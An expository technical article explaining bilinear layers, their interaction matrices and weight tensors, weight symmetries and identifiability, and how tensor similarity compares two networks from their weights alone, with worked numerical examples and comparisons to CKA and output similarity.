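# Attributing differences between two neural networks with bilinear layers and tensor networks

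## Bilinear layers and the weight tensor

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output using many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Two networks with the same layout can behave differently, for example because one is a copy of the other that was trained further on new material (fine-tuning), or because the two started training from different random weights. In either case, we can ask which of their parts cause the difference. The answer might name particular outputs, patterns in the input, or layers and units inside the network.

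For most networks, nobody can answer this from the weights alone. A small family of networks, built only from multiplications and additions, is easier to analyze because each one is a polynomial in its inputs, whose coefficients can be calculated from the weights with a known formula. Polynomials are easy to subtract, and *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) uses this to compare whole networks without running them on any data. The method relies on a component called the bilinear layer.

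### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

Most networks alternate between two operations. The first multiplies the input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W. The second applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, to each entry of the result. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix and could learn only linear relations.

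In a ReLU layer, the effect of a weight depends on the input. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs the difference when x₁ is larger than x₂, so the weight of −1 on x₂ matters. When x₁ is clearly smaller, the unit outputs zero, and a small change to that weight has no effect. More generally, Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes ReLU(Wx) as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication and m(x) is a list of ones and zeros recording which units are on. This is circular as an explanation of the layer, because the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x. A layer of 20 ReLU units has up to 2²⁰ on-off patterns, about a million, each with its own linear map.

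Smoother activation functions have no sudden switch, but they do not help much. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) note in *Weight-based Decomposition* that activation functions typically introduce interactions of all orders among the inputs, such as pairs and triples.

This makes it hard to compare two networks by their weights. If fine-tuning doubles a weight, whether the network's behaviour changes depends on which inputs activate the unit and what later layers do with its output, and we can't tell either from that weight alone.

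### The bilinear layer

A bilinear layer does without the entrywise function. It applies two matrices, L and R, to the same input, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix, D, to the product:

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

In Sharkey's terms, Lx replaces the on-off list m(x). Like m(x), it modifies what Rx passes on, but it is a linear function of the input, and the matrix L describes it completely.

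To see what the layer computes, follow one hidden unit, number h. Write lₕ and rₕ for the h-th rows of L and R, treated as column vectors. The unit's value is the product (lₕᵀx)(rₕᵀx), which is the same as xᵀ(lₕrₕᵀ)x. Here lₕrₕᵀ is a square matrix: its entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of lₕ times the j-th entry of rₕ. Now choose an output direction u. This may be a single output, such as a classifier's score for the digit 3, or a combination such as the score for "true" minus the score for "false". The output along u is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the matrices simply add:

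uᵀD((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₕ (uᵀD)ₕ lₕrₕᵀ

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) calls Q an interaction matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ in the output. The formula is exact for every input.

A case with two inputs, two hidden units and one output fits on a few lines:

```
L = [ 1   1 ]     R = [ 1  -1 ]     D = [ 1   3 ]
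    [ 1   0 ]         [ 0   1 ]
```

The first unit multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. The second multiplies x₁ by x₂, and D adds three times the second unit to the first. In matrix form the first unit contributes the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and the second contributes three times the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding them gives

```
Q = [ 1   2 ]
    [ 1  -1 ]
```

and so the output is x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − x₂². For the input (2, 1) the two units have the values 3 and 2, which makes 3 + 3·2 = 9; the polynomial gives 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 as well.

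Suppose fine-tuning changes the 3 in D to a 5. The top right entry of Q then rises from 2 to 4, and the output changes by exactly 2x₁x₂ for every input. The approach aims to produce statements of this kind. In the original Q, the off-diagonal entries 2 and 1 affect the output only through their sum, so a different matrix could describe the same function. Replacing both entries with their average, a step called symmetrisation, removes this ambiguity.

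In a large network, the individual coordinates of x rarely mean much, so researchers look instead for directions, or features, that represent something recognisable. The interaction matrix Q also describes how these features combine. If the input is a mixture a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ of two feature directions, the output is the sum of the four terms aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀQdⱼ). Sharkey showed that the same holds for any number of features, so they combine only in pairs.

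Pearce and colleagues describe an output feature that responds to negations such as "not" and "never" in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In its interaction matrix, features for negation words have large positive entries with features that promote words like "bad", while neither kind interacts much with itself. The output feature therefore needs both kinds to be active at once, much like an AND gate. They picked this case by hand because it was clear, so it is better evidence that interaction matrices can be read this way than that they usually can.

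### The constant input

A purely quadratic layer gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot represent a simple linear relation or a fixed threshold. Ordinary layers avoid this limitation with biases, which are constants added to the result of a matrix multiplication. A bilinear layer can include biases without changing the algebra if a 1 is added to the front of the input, so that x becomes (1, x), and each bias is stored as an extra column of L or R.

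With biases b and c the product expands to

(Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = (Lx) ⊙ (Rx) + c ⊙ (Lx) + b ⊙ (Rx) + b ⊙ c

The first term on the right holds the pairwise interactions, the two middle terms are linear in x, and the last is constant. All four fit into one enlarged interaction matrix, with the linear terms in its first row and column and the constant in its top left corner. In the example above, replacing the second unit's x₁ with x₁ + 4 would add 12x₂ to the output, which would appear in the enlarged matrix as a 12 in the entry that pairs the constant with x₂.

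Pearce and colleagues left biases out in most of their experiments and saw no harm to performance. The exception was a classifier that had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a hidden target. That task needs a threshold, and without a bias the model learned quadratic patterns that did not generalise.

### Tensors and contraction

There is one interaction matrix for each output. Stack them and the result is a block of numbers with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. Such a block is a tensor. The order of a tensor is its number of indices: a vector has order one, a matrix order two, and this block order three. It is the layer's weight tensor, and its entries are

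Aₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl et al., 2026) defines contraction, the basic operation on tensors, as summing over matched indices of two tensors while leaving the others free. The matrix product (AB)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ is a familiar example, where the sum is over the shared index k, and i and j remain free. Contracting a tensor of order N with one of order M over K shared indices gives a tensor of order N + M − 2K. Contracting the weight tensor with an output direction u therefore gives a tensor of order 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, the interaction matrix Q. Contracting Q with x on both sides gives a tensor of order zero, a single number, which is the output.

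A tensor network is a large tensor stored as smaller ones joined along shared indices. Physicists who study systems of many quantum particles developed much of the theory, and they draw these networks as diagrams. Each tensor is a shape with one line per index, and a line joining two shapes represents a contraction. A bilinear layer is a small tensor network because D, L and R share the hidden index h.

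Storing a bilinear layer as three matrices takes much less space than storing its full weight tensor. Each layer in the children's-story model of Pearce and colleagues has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, so its three matrices hold about 3.1 million numbers. The full tensor would have 512³ entries, or 134 million, which is four times the number of parameters in the whole model. In the comments on *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, a reader asked Riggs (2026) why not train the full tensor directly. Riggs gave size as the official reason but added that he had never tried it.

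### Stacked layers

One bilinear layer can express only quadratic relations. Stacking them raises the degree quickly. Let the first layer produce the values yₐ = xᵀQₐx, and let P be the interaction matrix for one output of the second layer. Then that output is

Σₐᵦ Pₐᵦ yₐ yᵦ = Σₐᵦ Pₐᵦ (xᵀQₐx)(xᵀQᵦx)

Each term contains four copies of x, so the result is a polynomial of degree four. If a second layer only squared the output of the earlier example, the network would compute x₁⁴ + 6x₁³x₂ + 7x₁²x₂² − 6x₁x₂³ + x₂⁴. A third layer would raise the degree to eight, and L layers give a degree of 2ᴸ.

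*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) unfolds such a stack into a tree. The last layer is the root, and each of its two input lines leads to a copy of the layer below. Each copy branches in the same way, until every branch ends at the same input x. Every tensor in the tree is linear in each of its inputs separately, so the nonlinearity comes entirely from feeding the same x into every branch. Copies of a layer share their weights, so in a three-layer network one altered first-layer weight enters the polynomial in four places.

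The tree is the only practical way to store such a network's weight tensor. Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer model with a 256-dimensional internal space and ten outputs to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. With that internal space as the input, the model's weight tensor has eight input indices and one output index, so it is of order nine and has about 1.8 × 10²⁰ entries, while the layers need only a few hundred thousand weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues observe that the tensor's order grows exponentially with depth while the number of stored coefficients grows only linearly, and that many useful functions of the tensor, including inner products, can be computed from the stored coefficients alone.

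The constant input matters even more here because it lets an L-layer stack contain terms of every degree up to 2ᴸ. Without it, the stack contains only terms of degree exactly 2ᴸ, which Dooms and colleagues regard as harmful because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms. In their trained model, after a change of basis that simplified the layers, interactions with the constant accounted for about 90% of the size of the first two layers' interaction matrices, so these layers were close to linear. A nominal degree of eight can therefore overstate how nonlinear a trained network is.

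Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain attention layers, in which each position in a text draws on other positions according to a table of weights called the attention pattern. The softmax function that normally produces this table is not a polynomial, so bilinear attention instead multiplies two linear attention patterns entry by entry, each computed with its own learned parameters. Each pattern is quadratic in the input, and the values that the layer mixes are linear in it, so the layer is a polynomial of degree five.

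### Where the idea came from

The bilinear layer was a by-product of work on performance. Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2016. These units multiply two linear maps of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. The same researchers suggested omitting that function, which leaves a bilinear layer, and credited this layer to Mnih and Hinton (2007). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested a range of these units in a language model, and the bilinear version did better than ReLU and nearly as well as the best variants. The paper offers no explanation for why these units work well beyond "divine benevolence".

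One of the best variants, SwiGLU, became a standard part of large models. *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* (2026), a second post by Riggs, lists DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among its users. SwiGLU computes D(swish(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), where swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Swish is the only difference from the bilinear layer, but it means the exact polynomial algebra no longer applies.

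Sharkey's 2023 note proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they do. It contained no experiments, but suggested that bilinear layers might let researchers compare the circuits of different models more directly and infer behaviour without necessarily running the model. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, ran experiments in a 2024 preprint, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They found recognisable stroke patterns in the weights of digit classifiers and, without running a classifier, constructed image perturbations that fooled it. Dooms and colleagues extended the algebra to deep stacks in 2025, and the comparison of two networks that Sharkey had anticipated followed in 2026.

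### Weights and activations

Most current interpretability work starts from activations, the values inside a network while it processes an input. Researchers record activations over a large body of data and look for patterns in them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. To compare two networks, they can train one such dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both at once. This works on any architecture, which is a large advantage. But Pearce and colleagues object that such dictionaries show which features are present without showing how the weights form them. Recordings also miss a network's response to a rare trigger if the data doesn't include that trigger. The coefficients of a polynomial cover every input, including rare triggers. However, most of those inputs will never be supplied,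 so a difference that looks large in the coefficients may matter little in use. The weights also don't come with labeled features. In the negation example, Pearce and colleagues read off the interactions between features that came from sparse autoencoders trained on data. Exact coefficients also fall far short of an explanation. Riggs, who works on these networks because they are the easier case, reports being unable so far to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

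## When different weights compute the same function

Many different settings of a bilinear network's weights compute exactly the same function. Subtracting the matrices of two networks of the same shape entry by entry (L from L, R from R and D from D) can therefore give large numbers even when the networks behave identically. This subtraction can work for a network and its fine-tuned copy because, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge, a training update doesn't arbitrarily reshuffle the weights. It fails for networks trained from different random starts. Other kinds of neural networks have the same redundancy, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) calls accounting for it crucial for tasks such as merging models.

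### Reordering, rescaling and swapping

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Take the earlier example, whose output is x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − x₂², and list its two units in the opposite order:

```
original:    L = [ 1   1 ]    R = [ 1  -1 ]    D = [ 1   3 ]
                 [ 1   0 ]        [ 0   1 ]

reordered:   L = [ 1   0 ]    R = [ 0   1 ]    D = [ 3   1 ]
                 [ 1   1 ]        [ 1  -1 ]
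```

D adds the same two products in both cases, so the outputs agree for every input. But eight of the ten weights differ, and the cosine between the two lists of weights is 0.375 (it would be 1 if the lists matched). The hidden units of larger layers can be reordered in far more ways without changing the outputs. One layer of the children's-story model has 2,048 hidden units, which have about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴ possible orders.

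The scale of each unit is arbitrary too. A unit's value is a product, so multiplying its row of L by a and its row of R by b has no effect if its column of D is divided by ab. In the second unit of the example, 100x₁ could replace x₁ and 0.01x₂ could replace x₂. This also makes the size of a raw difference hard to interpret. Suppose training doubles that unit's contribution by changing R. The relevant entry of R rises from 1 to 2 in the original network and from 0.01 to 0.02 in the rescaled one. The output gains 3x₁x₂ in both networks, but the change in R is 100 times as large in the original.

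Finally, a unit's row of L can trade places with its row of R, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Reordering and rescaling leave the interaction matrix Q alone, since Q is a sum over units in which the scale factors cancel. A swap does change Q, because it transposes that unit's contribution. Swapping the two rows of the first unit in the original example has this effect:

```
Q = [ 1   2 ]    becomes    [  1   4 ]
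    [ 1  -1 ]               [ -1  -1 ]
```

The output is still x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − x₂², because the off-diagonal entries still add up to 3.

### The antisymmetric part

These two matrices have the same symmetric part. Any square matrix Q is the sum of S = (Q + Qᵀ)/2, which equals its own transpose, and K = (Q − Qᵀ)/2, which is antisymmetric: Kᵀ = −K. Pearce and colleagues give a one-line proof that K never affects the output. Since xᵀKx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, and so

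xᵀKx = (xᵀKx)ᵀ = xᵀKᵀx = −xᵀKx

Only zero equals its own negative.

In the example, the swap leaves S unchanged, with 1 and −1 on the diagonal and 1.5 in both other places. The off-diagonal entries of K change from ±0.5 to ±2.5. After the swap, K accounts for 12.5 of the 19 in the sum of Q's squared entries, so by this measure about two thirds of Q does not affect what the layer computes. Antisymmetric parts can also arise without a swap. For example, two extra units that contribute 7x₁x₂ and −7x₂x₁ cancel for every input, but they add 7 and −7 to the off-diagonal entries of Q.

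Symmetrisation keeps S and discards K. It is cheap for a bilinear layer, whose weight tensor becomes

½ Σₕ Dₖₕ (LₕᵢRₕⱼ + RₕᵢLₕⱼ)

This is again a bilinear layer, with twice as many hidden units. Dooms and colleagues symmetrise every layer of their networks after training, without changing what the networks compute. Fully symmetrising a tensor with n input indices means averaging over all n! orders of those indices.

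### Polarisation

For a single layer, symmetrisation removes all of the redundancy in the weight tensor. This follows from polarisation, a classical result that symmetric tensors of order n correspond one to one with homogeneous polynomials of degree n (those whose terms all have degree n). The constant input extends the correspondence to polynomials with lower-degree terms. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for networks with several outputs, in which the tensor is symmetric only in its input indices.

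In the quadratic case, a short formula recovers the matrix from the function. Write f for the output and eᵢ for the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then

Sᵢⱼ = ½ [f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ)]

In the example f(1, 1) = 3, f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = −1, so the off-diagonal entry is ½(3 − 1 + 1) = 1.5, as before. No other symmetric matrix gives the same function. At higher degrees, the symmetric tensor divides each coefficient equally among the possible orders of its variables. For instance, the cubic term 6x₁²x₂ puts a 2 in positions (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1).

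The symmetrised tensor of a single layer corresponds one-to-one with the function the layer computes, so the difference Δ between two layers' symmetrised tensors is zero exactly when the layers agree on every input. Tensor similarity is the cosine between the two tensors. It ignores overall scale, so it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

"Every input" here means every list of real numbers, which is stricter than requiring agreement only on the inputs a network will receive. If x₁ only takes the values 0 and 1, then x₁² and x₁ are always equal, but their tensors differ.

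### Changing the basis between layers

Stacking layers adds another redundancy, called gauge freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) works through the simplest case, two linear layers in a row. Multiplying the first layer's output by an invertible matrix doesn't change the result if the second layer first multiplies its input by the inverse. Similarly, for two bilinear layers in a row and any invertible matrix U, replacing D with UD in the first layer, and L and R with LU⁻¹ and RU⁻¹ in the second, leaves the result unchanged.

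Suppose the first layer produces y₁ and y₂ and the second multiplies them. Now let the first layer produce z₁ = y₁ + y₂ and z₂ = y₁ − y₂ instead. The second layer can compute the same output as (z₁² − z₂²)/4. Its symmetrised interaction matrix changes as follows:

```
[  0   1/2 ]    becomes    [ 1/4    0  ]
[ 1/2   0  ]               [  0   -1/4 ]
```

The two matrices have no nonzero position in common, so their inner product is 0. If we compared only the second layers, they would look completely different, although the two networks compute the same function. In the house-number model of Dooms and colleagues, U has 256² = 65,536 free entries at every junction. Comparing activations has the same problem, because the values y and z also differ.

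Gauge freedom does not affect the weight tensor of the whole network, because U and U⁻¹ cancel. It matters only when someone inspects or compares layers separately. Dooms and colleagues use this freedom to simplify a trained network by replacing each layer's weights with an orthonormal version and moving the remaining factor into the next layer.

Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These tie successive layers to a common basis, which fixes the gauge, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) covers a simple case, where each layer squares a linear map of its input, without biases, and adds the input back. It proves that for almost every choice of weights, the only other weights that compute the same function come from flipping the signs of whole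 rows. These layers all have the same width and have no matrix D, so the result doesn't carry over directly to bilinear layers. In a bilinear network, skip connections fix the basis between layers, but the hidden units inside each layer can still be reordered, rescaled and swapped.

### Why depth breaks the equivalence

Polarisation holds for tensors of any order, so in principle one could compare two deep networks by computing their full weight tensors and averaging each over all orders of its input indices. But these tensors are again too large. Even after symmetrisation, the three-layer house-number model would have about 5 × 10¹⁴ distinct coefficients for each output. Full averaging also destroys the tree of small tensors that makes other calculations feasible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore symmetrise each layer separately.

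Layer-wise symmetrisation averages over fewer index orders than full symmetrisation. A two-layer network has four input indices, arranged in two pairs, one for each copy of the first layer. Layer-wise symmetrisation can swap the indices within either pair and can swap the two pairs, but it always keeps each pair together. This gives 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 of the 24 possible orders. With three layers, it covers 128 of 40,320 orders.

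A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Let network A compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiply them in its second. Let network B compute x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ and multiply those. Both networks output x₁x₂x₃x₄. After layer-wise symmetrisation their tensors are:

| Network | Nonzero positions (i, j, k, l) | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | one pair is {1, 2}, the other is {3, 4} | 8 entries of 1/8 |
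| B | one pair is {1, 3}, the other is {2, 4} | 8 entries of 1/8 |

Here the pairs are (i, j) and (k, l). No position is nonzero in both tensors, so their inner product and tensor similarity are both 0. Averaging over all 24 orders of the four indices would instead turn both into the same tensor, with 24 nonzero entries of 1/24. The recursion that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use for deep networks also gives 0, which it reaches at the first layer because A and B share no first-layer product.

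Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that two networks score 1 if and only if their functions are proportional, but the proof assumes full symmetrisation. With layer-wise symmetrisation, a score of 1 still implies proportional functions, because proportional tensors always give proportional outputs. However, networks that compute the same function can score as low as 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present the layer-wise version as sound for networks with the same tree structure, but A and B share a tree structure and are a counterexample.

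The error can also mislead about where two networks differ. Usevich and colleagues give two networks, built from layers of squares, that compute the same pair of outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network computes the second output as written, and the other computes it as (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)². They use the example to show that a deep network can have two essentially different sets of weights, but it is also a useful test of layer-wise comparison. Calculated by hand, the tensor similarity is 0.41 for the whole networks, 1 for the slices belonging to the first output, and 0 for those belonging to the second. Anyone using these slices to locate the difference would place it entirely in the second output, even though both networks compute the same function there.

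For deep networks, a high score is reliable evidence of similarity, but a low score could reflect either a different function or the same function built differently. The second case is probably least likely for a network and its fine-tuned copy, because they start from identical tensors. Networks trained from different random starts may well group the same products in different ways. A quick check for exact equality is to run both networks on one random list of numbers, since two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point. This check requires no dataset, but it can't show where the networks differ, and trained networks are rarely exactly equal.

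### When the function determines the units

To assign a difference to particular hidden units, we need more than a match between tensors. We also need to know whether the function determines the units. In the running example it does not, because the polynomial factorises:

x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − x₂² ≈ (x₁ − 0.303x₂)(x₁ + 3.303x₂)

One unit can therefore compute the same function as the original two. If fine-tuning changes this function, whether the change is in the second unit depends on which of the equivalent layers we happened to start from.

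Additional outputs constrain the units more, because the same units must produce all of them. The weight tensor is a sum with one term per unit, the outer product of the unit's column of D, row of L and row of R. Such a sum of rank-one terms is called a CP decomposition. A matrix of rank two or more can always be split into rank-one terms in many ways, but for tensors with three indices the split is often unique, up to reordering and rescaling.

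Kruskal's theorem is the best-known condition for this. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. In the form given in *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025), the decomposition into r terms is unique if

k(D) + k(L) + k(R) ≥ 2r + 2

The running example has r = 2 and Kruskal ranks of 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5, but the condition requires 6. No layer with a single output can satisfy the condition, since k(D) is then at most 1 and the other two ranks are at most r. Adding a second output equal to x₁x₂ raises k(D) to 2, so the condition holds.

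The function still does not determine the units. The theorem applies to the weight tensor before symmetrisation, but the function determines only the symmetrised tensor. A layer with one unit per output could also produce the two outputs, x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − x₂² and x₁x₂, using the factorisation above for the first. No reordering, rescaling or swap turns the original units into these.

Realistic layers tend to be too wide to meet Kruskal's condition. In a layer of the children's-story model, each of the three ranks is at most 512, so their sum is at most 1,536, but the condition requires at least 4,098. The decomposition may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not, in general, necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) stresses.

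More is known when L and R are equal, so that each unit squares a single linear map. The tensor is then symmetric, so the function determines it uniquely. Usevich and colleagues study deep networks of this type, including ones that use powers higher than squares. Their main theorem reduces the deep case to the shallow one. Roughly, the whole network is identifiable if each pair of successive weight matrices is identifiable on its own with somewhat fewer inputs. For squares, this covers networks that have at least two outputs and whose layers never get wider from input to output.

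"Identifiable" here means that, for almost every choice of weights, only finitely many essentially different settings compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that there is just one, but have not proved it. Their pair of networks with the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² shows why the qualifier "almost every" is needed. They also prove that if a network has even one hidden unit more than it needs, infinitely many settings compute its function. Trained networks may often come close to having such spare units. Dooms and colleagues, for example, could discard about 70% of the dimensions between the layers of their house-number model without losing accuracy.

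Stronger uniqueness results exist, but for much higher powers. In *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, Massarenti and Mella (2025) prove that the weights of almost every network with several outputs are unique, up to reordering and rescaling, if the power in each hidden layer is at least one less than twice the layer's width. For a layer of 256 units, that means a power of at least 511. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that, for general polynomial activation functions of high degree, the weights of networks with one hidden layer are unique up to reordering. They conjecture the same for deep networks.

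None of these theorems covers units that multiply two different linear maps, as those in bilinear layers do. The function of a single bilinear layer determines its symmetrised tensor but not its hidden units, so dividing a difference among outputs and input directions is better justified than dividing it among hidden units.

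## Measuring the difference from weights alone

Subtracting one layer's symmetrised weight tensor from another's gives the difference tensor, Δ. In the running example, where fine-tuning changed a 3 in D to a 5, the subtraction is

```
[  1   2.5 ]     [  1   1.5 ]     [ 0   1 ]
[ 2.5  -1  ]  -  [ 1.5  -1  ]  =  [ 1   0 ]
```

As an interaction matrix, Δ represents the polynomial 2x₁x₂, which is the same change in the output as before. The two layers don't need the same number of hidden units.

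Δ is also the weight tensor of a network that we could build. For two single layers, we put their hidden units side by side and reverse the signs in one layer's D. For two deep stacks, we run them in parallel and subtract their outputs in the last layer. Any calculation that works for a bilinear network therefore also works for a difference, but the network is wider. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this to test whether a third network contains a given change, by taking the cosine between that network's tensor and a Δ computed from two others.

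### Inner product and cosine

The inner product of two weight tensors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

⟨A, B⟩ = Σ A(k, i₁, …, iₙ) · B(k, i₁, …, iₙ)

Here k runs over the outputs and each i over the inputs. The norm ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. For the original and fine-tuned layers above, the inner product is 1 + 1 + 2(1.5 · 2.5) = 9.5 and the squared norms are 6.5 and 14.5, so the cosine is 9.5/√(6.5 · 14.5) = 0.979.

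This version counts every entry of the tensors equally. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity more generally, with a metric M that sets how much each pair of coefficients counts:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The norms in the denominator use the same M, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. Below, "plain" means the version with equal weights, applied after symmetrisation.

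Tensor similarity and the norm of Δ can lead to different conclusions. If fine-tuning doubles every output, the similarity is 1, but Δ has the same norm as the original network. For a classifier that picks the highest score, doubling changes no decision, though it makes the probabilities more extreme. Whether that counts as a difference depends on the purpose, so both numbers are worth reporting.

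One follows from the other if the norms are known, since

‖Δ‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩

In the example this is 6.5 + 14.5 − 19 = 2. For a small update, the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers. If Δ is a thousandth of the size of the network, its squared norm is about a millionth of the other terms, which is close to the limit of single precision (about seven digits). Measuring light fine-tuning this way therefore requires higher precision.

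### How tensor similarity differs from other measures

The simplest alternative is the cosine between the two networks' lists of weights, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call matrix similarity. It can be far too low, as the layer with reordered units showed, or far too high. Suppose two layers share two units that compute 10x₁x₂ and −10x₂x₁, which cancel for every input. A third unit computes x₁² in one layer and x₂² in the other. The plain tensor similarity is 0, but the cosine between the lists of weights is 205/207, or about 0.99, because the large cancelling weights dominate it.

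Another option is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare their outputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) calls this functional similarity. The most relevant version here is output similarity, the cosine between the two networks' outputs over a set of inputs. Symmetries of the weights don't affect it, because it is computed only from outputs. But it depends on the inputs, and some other measures of functional similarity are coarse. For example, the survey covers the disagreement rate, the share of inputs that two classifiers label differently. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them, however differently they work.

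The survey's other main category, representational similarity, compares activations inside the networks. A common choice is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. To calculate it, run N inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each. For the first network, make an N × N table S whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j. Make a table S′ for the second network in the same way. Then compute

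HSIC(S, S′) = tr(S H S′ H) / (N − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(S, S′) / √(HSIC(S, S) · HSIC(S′, S′))

where the matrix H subtracts averages and HSIC stands for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1.

CKA is high when pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. It does not match individual units between the networks, so the two layers can have different widths, and rotating or uniformly scaling the activations has no effect. This removes only part of the gauge freedom between layers, because stretching one hidden direction more than another changes CKA, even if the next layer undoes the stretch.

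CKA ignores rotations, which is a drawback at the output, where each coordinate has a fixed meaning. Swapping a digit classifier's scores for 3 and 8 makes it get nearly every 3 and 8 wrong, but CKA between the original and swapped outputs is exactly 1 because exchanging two coordinates is an orthogonal transformation. CKA is also 1 if one network's outputs are the negatives of the other's, whereas tensor similarity would be −1. A high CKA on the output scores, one of the baselines Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same thing.

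| Measure | What it compares | Needs inputs | Affected by reordering hidden units | Detects exchanged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix similarity | Weights, entry by entry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output similarity | Outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| CKA | Which inputs each network treats as alike | Yes | No | No |
| Tensor similarity | Coefficients of the polynomial | No | No | Yes |

### Computing the inner product layer by layer

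For a deep network the weight tensor is too large to write down, so the sum over its entries has to happen indirectly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues adapt a method from Dooms and colleagues that works through the layers in order and keeps only a small matrix G of inner products, known as a Gram matrix. With subscripts A and B for the two networks, the calculation is:

```
G = identity matrix, with one row and column per input
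for each layer, from first to last:
    LL = L_A G L_Bᵀ        RR = R_A G R_Bᵀ
    LR = L_A G R_Bᵀ        RL = R_A G L_Bᵀ
    G  = ½ D_A (LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL) D_Bᵀ
inner product = trace of G
```

To see why this works, compare one hidden unit of A, which computes (lᵀx)(rᵀx), with one hidden unit of B, which computes (l′ᵀx)(r′ᵀx). Their symmetrised matrices are ½(lrᵀ + rlᵀ) and ½(l′r′ᵀ + r′l′ᵀ), and the inner product of these is

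½[(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)]

The first term pairs L with L and R with R. The second pairs each network's L with the other's R, in case one network has its two rows swapped. The four matrix products give these dot products for every pair of units, and D_A and D_B then combine the units into outputs.

For the original and fine-tuned layers of the example, L and R are the same in both. The matrices come out as

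```
LL = [ 2  1 ]    RR = [  2  -1 ]    LR = RL = [ 0  1 ]
     [ 1  1 ]         [ -1   1 ]              [ 1  0 ]

½ (LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL) = [ 2   0  ]
                        [ 0  0.5 ]
```

The zeros mean that the two units compute unrelated products. With D_A = (1, 3) and D_B = (1, 5), the result is 1 · 2 · 1 + 3 · 0.5 · 5 = 9.5, as before. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give the step without the factor ½. Omitting it multiplies all inner products between networks of a given depth by the same number, so it doesn't affect the cosine.

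After the first layer, the entry of G in row a and column b is the inner product of A's a-th intermediate value with B's b-th. The calculation for the second layer uses these inner products because that layer's inputs are polynomials instead of coordinates. The many copies of the first layer in the unfolded tree are identical, so one G is enough for all of them. The trace of the final G is the sum of the inner products of matching outputs. A purely linear layer W replaces G with W_A G W_Bᵀ.

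G is generally not symmetric because its rows belong to one network and its columns to the other. A change of basis between layers alters G but not the final score. The recursion symmetrises at each layer, so a low score for deep networks is ambiguous.

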